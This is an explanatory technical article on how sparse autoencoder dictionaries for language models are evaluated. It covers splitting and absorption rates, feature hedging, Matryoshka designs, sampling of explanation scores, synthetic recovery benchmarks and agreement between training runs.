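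Many dense latents can be a sign that an autoencoder has stopped finding sparse structure, particularly if reconstruction also stops improving as the dictionary grows. A few dozen in a dictionary of thousands are normal for a language model, and some have a demonstrated function. If a developer reports none, the most likely reason is a penalty on frequent firing, like the one McDougall and colleagues disclosed. They also found that frequently firing latents had slightly lower explanation scores than rare ones, so such a penalty could raise a dictionary's average score a little even if its latents captured the model's features no better.

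## What do splitting and absorption rates measure?

A latent can fire at an ordinary frequency and have a high explanation score, yet fail to fire on some of the text that fits its description. Researchers need labeled text to find these gaps, and most use spelling because they can label every word in a model's vocabulary by its first letter. They then check which latents fire on words starting with, for example, S. A splitting rate counts how many latents together represent one letter. An absorption rate estimates how often none of those latents fires on a word because a more specific latent represents the letter instead.

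Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) devised both tests in *A is for Absorption* and applied them mainly to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

### Counting splits with a probe

In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the model's first layer, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L. One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L".

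To detect such splits automatically, they train a probe to recognise a letter from the latents' activations. The probe may use only one latent at first, then two, and so on up to 15. They measure its success by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If allowing the probe one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, that latent counts as part of a split. For L, F1 rose by about 0.08 from one latent to two, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, each additional latent added less than 0.01, so N was not split.

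Suppose one latent fires on 85% of the L tokens and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.85, so F1 is 0.92. If a second latent covers the other 15%, F1 rises by 0.08 to 1. A second latent that covers less than about 6% of the L tokens raises F1 by less than 0.03 and does not count as a split. Chanin and colleagues say that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. In this simple case, a second latent would have to cover 2% of the L tokens to count as a split at a threshold of 0.01, and nearly 10% at 0.05.

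Letters split more often in dictionaries with a low L0. Researchers still use the test. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies it to a new autoencoder design, but treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4.

### No single right level of detail

Fewer splits may not be better. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting a problem in itself, because both L latents are easy to identify and a user might want either one latent or two. Splitting does more harm when no latent for the general concept remains. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, even though the model may use that concept.

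If there were one correct list of features, a splitting rate would have a correct value. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a dictionary can provide such a list. Such a list would have to be unique and complete, and its units could not break down into smaller ones. The paper used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

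One test of a dictionary's completeness is to insert latents from a larger dictionary into it. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted latent captures something the smaller dictionary lacks. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary is representing the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these fires on "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 otherwise. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was evidently missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

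Another problem with larger dictionaries is that they can give combinations of features their own latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. Pressure for sparsity therefore favours a latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the components explained only 55% of the variance in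 the directions, so many latents may be only partly combinations of simpler ones.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task. The list is not unique even at a fixed size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their features.

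A splitting rate has no target value, because how much splitting is useful depends on the task. Separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L may help someone who studies capitalisation but inconvenience someone who needs to detect every L. The rate can show which of two dictionaries divides the letters more finely, but not which is better.

### A latent that is silent on "short"

Absorption is harder to defend than splitting because it makes a latent's apparent meaning wrong. In a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81 as a detector of S. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe on the model's activations can detect the S. Instead, another latent fires that responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT".

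The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent does on other S words, so the two add similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the S component from that latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the latent was supplying the S as well as the word's meaning.

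### Why silence costs nothing in reconstruction

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the pattern with four artificial features whose directions were at right angles to each other. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents learned each one perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned a mixture of both directions.

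Write the two directions as $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of length 1. In the absorbed solution, the general latent has encoder weights $f_0 - f_1$, and the specific latent has the decoder direction $f_0 + f_1$. When both features are present, the general latent's activation is

$$(f_0 - f_1) \cdot (f_0 + f_1) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The specific latent fires with strength 1 and rebuilds $f_0 + f_1$ on its own.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Activations without absorption (general, specific) | Activations with absorption (general, specific) |
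|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both solutions rebuild every input exactly. Without absorption, the average total activation of the two latents is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30, and with absorption it is 0.25. Their contribution to L0 falls by the same amount. A loss that penalises activation is therefore lower with absorption, even though absorption makes the general latent a worse detector of feature 0.

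This calculation lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1. If the developer fixes the length at 1, the latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild both features. The total activation is then 0.27, so absorption still reduces the total, but by less.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied, the specific latent could not always represent the right amount of it, so the general latent sometimes fired weakly to make up the difference. With both features at full strength, the general latent's activation was 0.22 instead of 1. When feature 0 dropped to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on activation but limits the number of active latents. Under that limit, absorbing a feature allows another latent to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

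### The original absorption rate

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues calculate the rate in real dictionaries as follows:

1. They train a probe on the model's activations to recognise the letter, and use the F1 test to find the letter's main latents.
2. They collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, they draw a random 200.
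3. They put each token into a prompt that asks for its first letter, and estimate how switching off each latent would change the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average for the other 25.
4. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions. Its direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's, and its effect must exceed the next largest by at least 1.0.

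The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe correctly recognises 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents do not activate on 150 of them. If 40 of the 150 meet both conditions, the absorption rate is 4%, even though the main latents miss 15% of the tokens. The other 110 may be ordinary errors or kinds of absorption that the test does not count.

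Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they expect any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work about as well as 1.0. In the "short" example, one latent had an effect above 6 and every other latent's was below 0.5, so the lead was well above the cutoff.

They consider the rate a conservative estimate. It excludes cases where several latents absorb a letter together, because none of them has a large enough lead. It also excludes partial absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive.

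The boundary between splitting and absorption is partly a convention, because it also depends on the choice of F1 threshold. At a threshold of 0.03, a latent that covers 5% of the S tokens is too small to count as a split, so its tokens can count as absorbed. At 0.01, it might count as a main latent, and the same tokens would no longer be misses.

### Width, L0 and layer

Absorption rates rise as dictionaries get wider and as L0 falls. Both effects fit the toy model, since a wider dictionary has room for latents as specific as "short", and a lower L0 makes each saved latent more valuable. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Dvořák, 2026) reproduced the effect of L0 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With about 16,000 latents, the rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

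Raising L0 can reduce absorption but also lower precision. Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. The dictionary with the least absorption may therefore have letter latents that often fire on the wrong letters. In the first 13 layers, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates showed no clear trend by layer and varied widely between letters.

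The original test does not work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it answers, so switching off latents at the word hardly changes the answer. The test would measure almost no absorption in these layers even if the general latents had the same gaps.

### SAEBench's projection score

To cover all layers, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the switching-off experiment with a measure of what each latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent with activation $a_i$ and direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$ to the probe's direction $p$. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total of the other latents that count as absorbing. The score for a token is

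$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

The score is zero if the main latents account for all of the letter in the model's activation. A dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench publishes one minus this average so that higher is better.

The test has two versions. In the December 2024 release, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the main latents had to miss the token, and another latent had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and contribute at least 40% of the letter signal. The version in the 2025 paper was meant to include partial and shared absorption, which had been found to be common and sometimes accounted for most cases in a dictionary. Its published settings lower both thresholds until they exclude nothing and let every latent with a positive contribution count as absorbing.

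The following invented tokens show how much the choice matters. In each case, the letter's total strength in the model's activation is 10.

| Token | Contributions to the letter | Effect of switching off | Original test | SAEBench 2024 | SAEBench 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Main latent 0, one other 8 | 6.0, next largest 0.4 | Absorbed | Absorbed | 1.0 |
| B | Main latent 7, a specific latent 2, ten unrelated latents 0.2 each | Not tested | Not absorbed | Not absorbed | 0.36 |
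| C | Main latent 0, two others 5 and 4 | 2.5 and 2.1 | Not absorbed | Absorbed | 1.0 |
| D | Main latent 0, one other 6 | 0.1 | Not absorbed | Absorbed | 1.0 |
| E | Main latent 0, all others together 0.3 | 0.1 | Not absorbed | Not absorbed | 1.0 |

B and C are forms of absorption that Chanin and colleagues knew their test would not count. In D, a latent contains the letter's direction, but the model does not rely on it to answer. In E, the dictionary fails to represent the letter, but the 2025 formula still gives the maximum score because $M$ is zero and $A$ is slightly positive. Small overlaps between unrelated directions also raise B's score from 0.22 to 0.36. Only positive overlaps count, so negative ones cannot cancel them. A score at these settings therefore mixes absorption with ordinary misses and chance overlap.

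The original test can show that the model depends on a particular latent, at least for one kind of prompt, while the projection score describes what the reconstruction contains, whether or not the model uses it. Neither is simply the correct measure, and an outsider can learn little from an "absorption rate" reported without the version and its thresholds. How much the score varies between runs is also unclear, since Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench excluded absorption on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

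### Capitalised words

Dvořák ran both kinds of test on whether a word starts with a capital letter, rather than on spelling. The projection test detected absorption for 12% of 130 tokens (95% interval 7.7% to 19.1%), compared with 3% (1.4% to 8.1%) when a random direction replaced the one for capitalisation. The switching-off test detected no absorption in 727 candidate tokens for Gemma 2 2B and 273 for Gemma 2 9B.

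Dvořák checked whether the zero arose because the larger model couldn't do the task or because the switching-off test couldn't detect absorption. The model identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy, and the test detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, at a rate of 4.5%. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, so that accuracy fell to about 90%, the rate was still 1.7 to 3.5%. If the true rate for capitalised words were 1.7%, the chance of finding no absorption in 273 tokens would be about 1%.

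Dvořák concludes that the projection test over-reports absorption for capitalisation, possibly because the dictionary spreads this common concept over several latents. The switching-off test's result of zero does not quite establish this, because that test requires one dominant latent and would also give zero if several latents absorbed capitalisation together. Its result also depends on how well the model does the task. For spelling, the switching-off rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection result stayed at about 60%.

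Dvořák's projection test also checked for a single dominant latent, whereas the 2025 SAEBench score adds up all positive contributions. The 12% therefore does not estimate the SAEBench score, which could well be higher.

This is one small study by a single author, who acknowledges that the effect is marginal. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough examples, and all the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. The study does not seem to have been independently replicated yet. The closest later work, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. It uses projections for both partial and full absorption, so it does not test whether the two methods disagree. The original study is a reason to doubt that absorption rates for spelling carry over to other concepts, but it is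 not strong evidence about which method is right.

### How absorption escapes an explanation score

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a latent for US cities that does not fire on "New York" or "Detroit". An explainer given only passages where the latent fires will probably describe it as "cities in the USA". Scoring could reveal the error only if the test included a passage about Detroit on which the latent did not fire.

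That is unlikely in SAEBench's test, where only the ten random windows could include one. Suppose one window in 100 mentions a US city, and 5% of those windows mention only Detroit. A random window has a one in 2,000 chance of exposing the gap, and ten windows have a chance of about 0.5%. If one does expose it, the latent loses only one answer out of 14, so the expected loss is 0.0004, far below Chanin's minimum reliable difference of 0.016.

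Explanation scores can improve while absorption gets worse. In SAEBench, explanation scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A lower L0 also tended to make latents easier to interpret but increased absorption. A developer who chose settings for a high average explanation score could therefore end up with more gaps in the general latents.

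Tests that emphasise a latent's strongest activations also miss the cases where it fails to fire. This matters most when someone wants to use a latent to detect something such as deceptive behaviour, because it could miss the cases that have their own more specific latent.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues trained increasingly large dictionaries on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

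Their Matryoshka design discourages this by training nested dictionaries together. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the sizes are $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

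In the four-feature example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent. When features 0 and 1 are both present, the dictionary's squared error is 1 if that latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, since nothing is then reconstructed. Both features are present in 5% of inputs, so not firing on them adds 0.05 to the average error. In an ordinary dictionary the same gap adds no error, but here the specific latent cannot compensate because it belongs only to the larger dictionary.

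Bussmann and colleagues found that this design recovered the true features in an artificial hierarchy where an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, it had much less absorption than the standard designs but slightly worse reconstruction. The advantage was confirmed in SAEBench, most clearly for dictionaries of 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues reported that hierarchical designs led by 30 to 40% on absorption and the removal of spurious correlations.

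### Feature hedging

The smallest nested dictionaries have fewer latents than there are features to reconstruct. Chanin and colleagues show that a latent then tends to mix in parts of other, correlated features, an effect they call *feature hedging*.

The same example shows why. A single latent has to reconstruct both features, and feature 1 is present in a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 0. If the latent's direction is $f_0 + c f_1$ and it always fires at strength 1, its average error is

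$$0.20\,c^2 + 0.05\,(1 - c)^2$$

The error is 0.05 when the latent represents feature 0 alone ($c = 0$) but falls to 0.04 at $c = 0.2$, where the latent mixes the two features and represents neither exactly. When Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one latent on features with these frequencies, the latent's component along the rarer feature was about a quarter as large as its component along the main one. A stronger sparsity penalty did not fix this, because the mixing does not make the latent fire more often.

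| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Dictionary size | Worse in wide dictionaries | Worse in narrow dictionaries |
| Related features | One always implies the other | Any correlation can be enough |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent on some cases | Contains part of another feature |

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents represent. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along 64 random directions. In one case, a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages caused the largest change in a latent for the HTML attribute that introduces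 such links.

Hedging on Gemma 2 2B was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents. But random directions may be too easy a baseline, because trained latents point in the directions where activations vary most, and ordinary drift during training probably moves the old latents along those same directions.

Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller nested dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller dictionary gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained dictionaries with five nested sizes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, using ten random seeds for each setting. Giving each size 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one kept absorption low and beat both the standard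 Matryoshka design and an ordinary dictionary on probing, splitting and the measure based on switching off the latents for one category of text.

The result for removing spurious correlations was an exception. It improved with more weight on the smaller dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why. Chanin's 2026 audit found that this measure and the one based on switching off latents can both get worse as a dictionary trains, and advised against using either to evaluate dictionaries. The splitting result depends on counting fewer splits as better, and the work of Leask and colleagues gives no general reason to do so. Probing is therefore the best evidence that the balanced design produces better latents.

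## Can a sample of latents speak for the whole dictionary?

An absorption rate usually covers 26 letters, and an average explanation score usually covers 100 to 1,000 latents. Developers publish both figures as properties of the whole dictionary. A random sample can estimate the average score well, but it reveals little about small groups of latents, latents that researchers dropped before scoring, or features that have no latent. A second training run on the same data may also produce a dictionary with largely different latents.

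### What a sample of 200 can estimate

Paulo and Belrose described and scored every latent in two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the latents below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these quartiles imply a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval for the average $\bar{s}$ of $n$ randomly chosen latents is then

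$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 200 latents, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.74. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so 200 latents out of 34 million would give the same interval if their scores varied as much. The interval does not account for changes that shift every latent's score at once, such as drawing different passages.

Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents from a dictionary of 73,728. Suppose 50 latents in that dictionary respond to deception. The chance that the sample includes even one of them is

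$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{50}{73{,}728}\right)^{200} \approx 0.13$$

| Latents sampled | 95% interval for the average | Chance of including any of the 50 | Smallest group with a 95% chance of being represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 0.026 | 7% | about 2,200 latents |
| 200 | ± 0.018 | 13% | about 1,100 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.008 | 49% | about 220 |
| 4,300 | ± 0.004 | 95% | 50 |

A sample large enough for a precise average can therefore miss a group of a thousand latents. Even if the whole dictionary were scored, the average would not reveal the group. If all 50 deception latents scored 0.5 instead of 0.9, the average would fall by only 0.0003.

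Sampling also saves little money for a dictionary of this size. At the prices Paulo, Mallen and colleagues reported for detection scoring, scoring all 73,728 latents would cost about $430. Anyone could then look up the scores of a particular group of latents. The cost becomes a serious obstacle only for dictionaries with millions of latents.

### Latents that drop out before scoring

The interval also depends on every latent having had an equal chance of being scored, but researchers cannot describe a latent that no passage activates. Korznikov and colleagues excluded dead latents, but the fully trained dictionary had so few that this made almost no difference.

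Exclusions matter more when the text sample is small. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each collection, or 320,000 tokens. A latent has to fire at least about once per 32,000 tokens to supply the explainer with ten different passages, and many interpretable latents fire less often than that. To get about 250 active latents per experiment, the researchers sampled 300 candidates for Pythia-160M but 2,000 for Apertus-8B, where latents fired less often.

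Suppose half of the candidates drop out and the other half average 0.80. The true average is 0.65 if the missing half would have scored 0.5, and 0.90 if they would have scored 1. A published interval of ± 0.02 around 0.80 does not reflect this range. The direction of the error is also unclear, since McDougall and colleagues found slightly higher scores for rare latents than for frequent ones. A developer can narrow the range by searching more text, or at least report how many candidates dropped out.

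### Equal weights or weights by firing frequency

Most studies choose latents at random and count each one equally. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind would rather give more weight to latents that fire often. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and fires on a fraction $\omega_i$ of tokens, the two averages are

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

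A dictionary's average score can weight all latents equally or weight each by how often it fires. The denominator of the firing-weighted average is L0, the mean number of latents active per token. Consider a dictionary of 10,000 latents in which 100 dense latents each fire on 20% of tokens and score 0.6, while the other 9,900 each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9. The equal-weight average is 0.90, but the firing-weighted average is only 0.70 because dense latents make up 20 of the about 30 latents active on a typical token.

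The weighted average of 0.70 is the better guide for someone reading which latents are active on a particular text, because dense latents will appear there constantly, while 0.90 is more useful for someone searching the dictionary for a rare concept. A sample that gives every latent an equal chance estimates the weighted average poorly, because 200 latents would include only about two dense ones, and 13% of such samples would include none. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire works better for that estimate.

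### Features that have no latent

Neither average covers features that the dictionary lacks. Leask and colleagues found that the smaller dictionary had no latent for "make sure", and explanation scores would not have revealed this gap even if every latent had a perfect score. Deleting the latents with the worst scores would even raise the average.

To count missing features, researchers need a complete list of the true ones, which they have only for data they made themselves. Korznikov and colleagues built each artificial activation as

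$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{3200} b_j\,c_j\,f_j$$

where the $f_j$ are 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, $b_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were present at a time. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their settings matched the truth, which no developer can arrange for a language model. Korznikov and colleagues then compared each true direction with the nearest latent direction, and looked for a cosine similarity above 0.8.

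When every feature was equally common, only TopK found them. In the more realistic version, the rarest features occurred about once in 316,000 inputs and the most common once in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in that version, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most frequent ones.

The feature frequencies help explain why the missing features reduced explained variance so little. They were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK may therefore have had directions for almost twice as many occurrences as the weakest of the other designs, yet its explained variance was the same. The other designs must have reconstructed much of the remainder with directions that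 match no single feature.

The percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models, because the artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones, and 3,200 features in 100 dimensions is only one possible degree of crowding. TopK's advantage also seems specific to this set-up, because on Gemma 2 2B, partly random dictionaries came about as close to the trained one with TopK as with other designs. However, the experiment is consistent with a mathematical analysis by Zhang, Wang and Wang, who conclude that standard autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse.

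Recovering a feature also requires a latent that fires for it, not just one with a matching direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can have the right decoder direction but almost never fire for its feature, because the *k* largest activations belong to other latents. A recovery rate based on directions alone would count that feature as found.

### A larger artificial test

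*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data that is meant to be more like a language model's activations. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, where a child feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings, as "dog" implies "animal" but excludes "bird". Some features are also correlated across trees, and feature frequencies fall off as word frequencies do.

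The benchmark measures directions and firing separately. For directions, it pairs latents one-to-one with true features so as to maximise the total similarity, then averages the cosines. With latent directions $w_j$, true directions $d_i$, $L$ latents and $N$ features, this *mean correlation coefficient* is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

For firing, it treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature and calculates F1.

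The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because developers expect real dictionaries to be too small as well. MCC averages over 4,096 latent-feature pairs and ignores the other 12,288 features. A dictionary that perfectly captured the 4,096 most frequent features would score 1 on both MCC and F1, even though three quarters of the features had no latent. So even when the true features are known, MCC measures the quality of the latents but not the completeness of the dictionary.

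None of the five designs in the original study scored close to 1. Matryoshka dictionaries did best despite poor explained variance, with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for ordinary probes trained on the labelled features. Matching Pursuit, which picks active latents one after another, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When *SynthSAEBench* represented the same features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, evidently because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

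These gaps can be narrowed. The 2026 blog post *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a developer of the benchmark left Anthropic's Claude to improve the autoencoders, giving it occasional suggestions. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The developer suspects that part of the gain is specific to this one artificial model, and tests on real language models had not yet produced clear results. The post also reports that a decoder trained on the true feature activations had an MCC of only about 0.87. Latents that fire at exactly the right times can therefore still have somewhat wrong directions, probably because they absorb parts of the features that have no latent of their own.

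Results on artificial data also depend on how researchers train the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark with their own training settings. Matryoshka, which had come first in the original study, came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 between true features and their nearest latents at an L0 of 20. TopK came first with 0.64. The two studies used different similarity measures, but that alone does not readily explain Matryoshka's drop. A recovery figure is therefore evidence only about a design trained in a particular way.

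### Measures that track recovery

In an audit of SAEBench, Chanin used this artificial model to test whether dictionaries with better features also get better benchmark scores. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries (five designs at seven L0 settings each) and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task, for example, might use only a few latents to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. The table gives rank correlations between the benchmark scores and MCC.

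| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature | 1 | 0.70 |
| | 4 | 0.76 |
| | 16 | 0.49 |
| Switching off the latents for one category | 10 | −0.03 |
| | 500 | 0.60 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 10 | 0.65 |
| | 500 | −0.64 |

The probing tasks in the table use features among the 4,096 most frequent, which the dictionary has room for. For rarer features, the correlation for a single latent was 0.01, as expected if the test responds to features the dictionary has learned. With 16 latents, probing accuracy was above 99% for nearly every trained dictionary, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy hardly differed between mediocre dictionaries and good ones.

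The other two tests did worse than their best correlations suggest. The test that switches off latents correlated more strongly with MCC on features that the dictionary was too small to include (0.42 with 10 latents) than on those it should contain. In the test for removing spurious correlations, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than one that Chanin had built from the true features.

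This check cannot test explanation scores, because artificial activations don't come from text and "feature 1,347" has no meaning to describe. It cannot test causal editing either, because that requires a language model whose answers can change. The audit therefore supports probing as a rough guide to recovery, but does not show whether a dictionary with a higher explanation score has recovered more true features.

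### Retraining with a new seed

Researchers have no list of true features, but they can at least check whether training finds the same features twice. Paulo and Belrose did this with dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with one in the other, maximising the total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

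By this test, the two Pythia-160M dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B dictionaries. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as the researchers added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for the original ReLU design than for TopK.

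Latents found in more runs had higher explanation scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a description about characters inside longer words. Random samples from the two dictionaries could have similar average scores, but a list of the concepts found in one would be a poor guide to the other.

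Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but few latents were near that average. Most reappeared in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder weights did not have to match.

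The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones, and were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect explanation score. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable ones. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. An equal-weight average therefore gives the unstable latents more influence than their effect on the model justifies.

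A latent that fails to reappear in a second run isn't necessarily noise. Suppose the first run learns three directions at right angles, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between them is 0.67, so no latent counts as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in real dictionaries, where the unstable latents changed from run to run but together spanned largely the same space. Each of these latents may be an arbitrary choice even though the group captures something real.

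The 0.7 cutoff can also miss real matches. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a latent whose most strongly activating passages showed the same pattern in all three runs, but whose cosine with its counterparts in the other two runs was 0.65 and 0.79.

### Agreement beyond chance

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want developers to report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction. But a raw similarity needs a null baseline, because with thousands of latents to choose from, even a random direction has a fairly close neighbour. For $M$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is roughly

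$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}$$

This slightly overestimates the true value. It gives about 0.16 for 16,384 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and considerably more in smaller models.

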